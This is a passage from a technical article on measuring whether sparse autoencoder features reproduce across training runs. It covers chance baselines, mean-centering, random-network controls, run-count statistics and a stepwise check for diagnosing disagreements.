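| What counts as the same answer | Raters who don't know the seeds see the same pattern | Same success, tokens, meaning or internal effect | A matching rule and a threshold |
| Null baseline | Pictures made for other units from the same seeds | Ordinary sentences, or prompts found for other units | Random dictionaries, and SAEs trained on an untrained network |
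| Test of function | Response to new photographs of the pattern | Response to new texts with the same meaning | Effect of removing each matched feature |

The researcher also has to decide how many runs to make and how much to change between them. Von Luxburg (2010), in *Clustering stability*, reviews the same problem for clustering algorithms. If too little changes between runs, they always agree, which von Luxburg calls trivial stability, but changing too much may destroy the structure the researcher hopes to find. SAE runs that share a starting dictionary are close to the trivial case.

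A small change in similarity can change whether a feature counts as matched if it lies near the threshold. Tajfar and Tajfar (2026), in *When can an interpretability claim be trusted?*, trained small dictionaries from three seeds on data whose true features they knew. They counted a true feature as recovered if its best cosine similarity with a learned direction reached a threshold. Of the true features, 55% were recovered with some seeds but not others, yet the average best cosine similarity differed by at most 0.0054 between seeds. This can happen when many features lie near the threshold and about as many rise above it as fall below it. Reporting the share of features within, say, 0.05 of the threshold therefore makes a percentage of matched features more informative.

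Tajfar and Tajfar also looked for guarantees that a recovered feature stays recovered. If a learned direction of length 1 moves by a distance e, its cosine with any true feature changes by at most e. A feature with a cosine of 0.85 therefore still meets a threshold of 0.7 if its match moves by no more than 0.15. But directions 0.15 apart have a cosine of 0.989 with each other, and matched features from different seeds are rarely that close. The guarantees always held in their tests, but they were too weak to be useful for any feature across seeds.

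### What chance alone would score

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions is 0 on average, with a standard deviation of about 1/√d. A feature's best match is the highest of F such values, where F is the number of features in the other dictionary. The highest of F draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 ln F) standard deviations above the average, so the best cosine by chance is about

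√(2 ln F / d)

For F = 16,384 and d = 768, this is √(2 × 9.70 / 768), or about 0.16. The approximation runs slightly high, and a more exact calculation gives about 0.14. The number of dimensions matters much more than the size of the dictionary:

| Features (F) | Dimensions (d) | Best cosine expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 128 | 0.39 |
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.16 |
| 65,536 | 768 | 0.17 |
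| 16,384 | 2,304 | 0.09 |

Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* derives this baseline more precisely, to within 0.03% of simulated random dictionaries. On a small 128-dimensional transformer that does modular arithmetic, TopK SAEs from different seeds reached a mean maximum cosine similarity of 0.73. That is 2.44 times the baseline, which implies a baseline of about 0.30.

Ratios like this can mislead, because a perfect score of 1 is only 3.3 times a baseline of 0.30. On Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, Liu reports scores of 4.3 to 4.7 times the baseline. For a dictionary of 10,000 features the baseline there would be about 0.13, so even 4.7 times as much is only about 0.63. A fairer scale sets chance to 0 and perfect agreement to 1, as the adjusted Rand index does:

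corrected score = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

On this scale, the small transformer scores about 0.61 and Pythia-410M about 0.57, although the ratios suggest that Pythia-410M is far more stable.

Without a baseline, a researcher can mistake chance similarity for weak agreement. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes short training runs in which reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between decoders was still within 1.5% of the baseline. In Liu's arithmetic network, reconstruction stopped improving within 20 epochs (passes through the training data), but agreement kept rising for more than 1,000 epochs.

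The ICML paper calls for a separate baseline for each measure. One-to-one matching scores lower by chance than nearest-neighbour matching, because it can't match two features to the same one. For firing overlap, the baseline depends on how often features fire. If two features each fire on a fraction p of inputs, independently of each other, their expected overlap is about p/(2 − p). That is 0.33 for features that fire on half of inputs and 0.005 for features that fire on 1%.

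Groups of images need a baseline too, for example when a researcher clusters them to look for facets. Von Luxburg notes that disagreement between clusterings grows with the number of clusters even if the data have no groups. One remedy is to shuffle each coordinate separately across the data points and cluster the result. Shuffling breaks up the clusters, unlike the rotation that Gupta and Kumar used as a baseline.

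Two features can match better than chance and still respond to very different things. Ghosh and colleagues give an example from Gemma 2 2B. In an SAE trained on 5 million tokens, one feature responds to medical words, especially about cancer. Its partner in an SAE trained on 500 million tokens responds to mathematics, code and formatting. The encoder and decoder matchings both paired these features, and their average cosine is between 0.4 and 0.6, at least four times what chance would give in the model's 2,304 dimensions.

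Some measures also need a ceiling, because repeating the same analysis can give different results. Choi and colleagues grouped the features of each dictionary with k-means and compared the groups between runs. Since k-means gives somewhat different groups each time, they scaled the score so that 1 means as much agreement as between two clusterings of the same dictionary. Their method scored 1 with about 192 features per group and 0.88 with about three. Repeated image searches from the same seed can provide a ceiling in the same way.

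### Data that lie away from zero

Cosine similarity depends on angles measured from the zero point of activation space. If all the activations lie off to one side of that point, any two of them have similar angles. Take two cluster centres, m + u and m + v, where m is the average activation. If u and v have length 1 and are at right angles to m and to each other, then

cos(m + u, m + v) = ‖m‖² / (‖m‖² + 1)

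With an average of length 0.75, the cosine is 0.36, even though the two centres differ from the average in unrelated ways.

Brzozowski and Chung clustered real activations with k-means, before and after subtracting the average activation from the data. For a layer of Pythia-160M, the subtraction reduced the average cosine between two cluster centres from 0.362 to 0.002. For DINOv2, it fell from 0.298 to −0.001.

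Comparison with a baseline of random directions would not reveal this problem. The best of 16,384 random directions in 768 dimensions reaches only about 0.16, so 0.362 would look like real agreement.

A nonzero average activation is mainly a problem for methods that build features out of activations, such as archetypal SAEs, because an ordinary SAE has a constant offset that can absorb the average. Subtracting the average before clustering or training fixes this. Fel and colleagues wrote that they standardized their data, which would have included this subtraction, but Brzozowski and Chung found no such step in the public code. They also recommend against full standardization for language models because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation makes the result depend on the choice of axes, which is arbitrary in a residual stream.

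### Networks that have learned nothing

Random directions are an easy baseline to beat, because activations have some structure even in an untrained network. A harder test is to train the same SAEs on a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues did this for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance.

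A language model described 100 features from each SAE, then used each description to judge whether marked words in new texts activated the feature. In many settings, especially with the larger models, the scores for random networks were close to those for trained ones. The scores fell to about chance only when Heap and colleagues replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh noise.

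A likely reason is that a random network still passes on information about which token it received, so a feature can respond to a single word and be described accurately. Features from random networks did respond to fewer different tokens, and this remained true in later layers, whereas features from trained networks became more varied.

The stability results were clearer on GPT-2. Descriptions of features from a random network could again score highly, but Gerasimov and colleagues found that the number of stable features collapsed for that network at a wide range of cosine thresholds. The stability test therefore detected a problem with these SAEs that the descriptions missed. The experiment covered only one architecture, so researchers working on other networks should run their own random-network control.

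Tests of function also need controls. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares ordinary SAEs with versions whose encoder or decoder keeps its random starting weights, or whose decoder directions can move only a little. The partly random versions did about as well as the ordinary ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting concepts with a few features (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the network's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72). Two SAEs with frozen random decoders from different seeds would have unrelated directions, yet both could pass tests like these.

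Benchmark scores also vary from run to run. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of benchmarks, partly by repeating them on a fixed SAE with new seeds. Chanin found several kinds of problem with two of them, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal, at their usual settings, and advises against using either. Gerasimov and colleagues' pooled SAE did slightly worse than an ordinary one on these two tests, so those differences may not be real.

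### How many runs

A reappearance probability is an estimate from a limited number of comparisons. If the true probability is p and there are N comparisons, the standard error of the estimate is

√(p(1 − p) / N)

For p = 0.5, the standard error is 0.18 with 8 comparisons and 0.05 with 95. A feature that reappears in 4 of 8 other runs could therefore have a true probability of reappearing from about 0.15 to 0.85.

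The formula fails at the extremes, where it gives an error of zero for a feature that reappears every time. A better approach is to find the lowest reappearance probability, p, that would still produce a match in every comparison 5% of the time. For 8 comparisons, p⁸ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.69.

| Other runs compared | Standard error if p = 0.5 | Lowest plausible p after a match in every run |
|---|---|---|
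| 2 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| 20 | 0.11 | 0.86 |
| 95 | 0.05 | 0.97 |

Three seeds, a common choice, give little information about the stability of any single feature. They can be enough for an average over a whole dictionary, because the errors for thousands of features partly cancel. They don't cancel completely, because one bad run lowers the scores of many features at once.

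The number of pairs is misleading because pairs share runs. Five runs form ten pairs, but each run belongs to four of them. If one run fails, so that its four pairs score 0.5 while the other six score 0.8, the average is 0.68. Treating the ten pairs as independent gives a standard error of about 0.05. The jackknife instead leaves out one run at a time and measures how much the average changes. The average is 0.80 without the failed run and 0.65 without any one of the others, which gives a standard error of 0.12.

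Another solution is to use each run only once, comparing run 1 with run 2, run 3 with run 4, and so on. Von Luxburg describes this design, which makes the pairs independent but gives only five comparisons from ten runs.

For a given feature, the 95 comparisons in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment are independent, so the formula above applies. But another run would contain different features, so they also checked how much the results varied when they started from each of five runs.

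Song and colleagues want papers to report consistency between runs as a standard measure, alongside reconstruction. The ICML paper adds agreement in activations on new data and a check against known features or effects on the network. A short report for an invented experiment might read: "We trained ten SAEs with different initial weights and the same data order. The average matched cosine was 0.74 (standard error over runs 0.02, chance 0.14). The matched cosine was above 0.7 for 61% of features and within 0.05 of that threshold for 9%. Activation similarity on new text averaged 0.66, and in 48% of matched pairs, both features had the same effect when removed."

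### Answers that are stable and wrong

Von Luxburg shows that runs can agree perfectly on a wrong answer. Suppose a dataset has three equal groups, at positions 0, 2 and 10 on a line, and a researcher runs k-means with two clusters. Merging the groups at 0 and 2 gives an average squared error of 0.67, while merging those at 2 and 10 gives 10.67. Every run therefore merges the first two, and the result is stable even though there are three groups.

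If the middle group moves to 5, merging it with either neighbour is equally good, and the runs disagree. The number of clusters is wrong in both cases, but comparing runs exposes the error only when the data are symmetrical. Von Luxburg presents a general version of this result for an ideal program that always finds the best clustering. With enough data, its runs agree if there is one best clustering and disagree if there are several, whether or not the number of clusters is right.

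In practice, k-means can get stuck before it finds the best clustering, which sometimes helps reveal that the researcher asked for too many clusters. Different starts then tend to split different groups, so their results disagree. Asking for too few clusters often produces no such disagreement.

*Selecting the Number of Clusters K with a Stability Trade-off* (Mourer, 2020) therefore adds a second requirement, that no cluster should itself split in a stable way. A similar check could work for SAE features. If the inputs that activate a stable feature divide into the same subgroups every time they are clustered, the feature may combine several concepts.

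Separate runs can also share a bias, such as the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes. If a feature's true coefficient is 1 and an SAE chooses z to minimize ½(1 − z)² + 0.2z, every run that finds the minimum gets z = 0.8. In general,

average squared error = bias² + variance

Agreement between runs depends only on their variance. Running more seeds can't reveal a bias that all the runs share, so to detect it the researcher has to change the method or use data with known features.

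Liu found that resetting dead features during training raised the agreement between runs to 0.888 at epoch 10, but agreement later fell below the level of runs without resets. Liu attributes the temporary rise to the training procedure, not to anything the SAEs had learned.

Agreement is still useful evidence. On artificial data, Choi and colleagues found that methods with more agreement between runs also came closer to the true features, with a correlation of 0.90 for dictionaries and 0.99 for coefficients. But these data fit the assumptions of an SAE, and the correlation might be weaker for activations that don't, such as those that lie along curves.

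### Finding the cause of a disagreement

Ghosh and colleagues prove that two SAEs trained on different amounts of data will end up with the same features under four conditions. The SAEs must have the same objective, the data must be plentiful, training must approach the best answer, and there must be only one best answer. When runs disagree, a researcher can look for the condition that failed, after making sure that the comparison itself is sound. The following order puts the cheapest checks first:

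| Step | Test | Conclusion if the answer is yes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the measure give a low score to a harmless change, such as a reordered dictionary or a shifted picture? | Faulty comparison |
| 2 | Does one result score clearly worse on the search's own objective, or improve with a longer search? | Failed search |
| 3 | Can each result replace the other on the same inputs, alone or as part of a group? | Equivalent descriptions |
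| 4 | Does the unit respond to new examples of both results, through separate causes? | Several facets |

If every answer is no, the researcher should report the cause as unknown. More than one cause can apply, so a yes at step 2 is a reason to repair the search and compare again.

For an image case, take the feature for beer-related objects in Choi and colleagues' ReLU SAE, which they trained on CLIP. Suppose that ten image searches on this feature return six bottle necks and four glasses full of bubbles. (The searches are invented, but the feature is real.)

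Raters who don't know which seed produced each picture sort the pictures into the same two groups, and shifting a picture doesn't change its group, so the comparison seems sound. The bottle necks reach an average activation of 9.1 and the glasses 8.8. This difference is smaller than the 0.5 variation between repeated searches from one seed, so neither kind of picture looks like a failure. One kind can't stand in for the other, because they show different objects. The researcher then collects new photographs of bottles without glasses and glasses without bottles, and both kinds activate the feature.

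There is some evidence for separate causes. Among the more specific beer features that Choi and colleagues' own method learned, five have a cosine above 0.7 with this one, but any two of the five share only 36% to 57% of the images that activate either. This suggests that CLIP represents what the five features respond to at least partly separately, so several facets are the most likely explanation. A stronger test would be to remove one of the five directions from CLIP's activations and check which photographs still activate the beer feature.

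Gerasimov and colleagues' main experiment, which found roughly 1,600 unstable features in a GPT-2 SAE, is a dictionary example with enough results to answer the first three questions. At step 1, the choice of matching method made almost no difference, so the comparison probably doesn't explain the instability, although a threshold of 0.7 may hide some moderate similarities.

At step 2, longer training removed only about a fifth of the instability, so failed search explains only part of the disagreement. At step 3, the unstable features from different runs span roughly the same subspace, so the best explanation for these features as a group is that they are equivalent descriptions.

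That conclusion doesn't settle the case of a single feature, such as the one for words that begin with "Tor". A researcher could look for a small combination of features in another run that fires on the same words and has the same effect when removed. If there is one, the second SAE represents the same thing differently. Otherwise, the second SAE may lack it, and an auditor who needs that feature should keep the first SAE.
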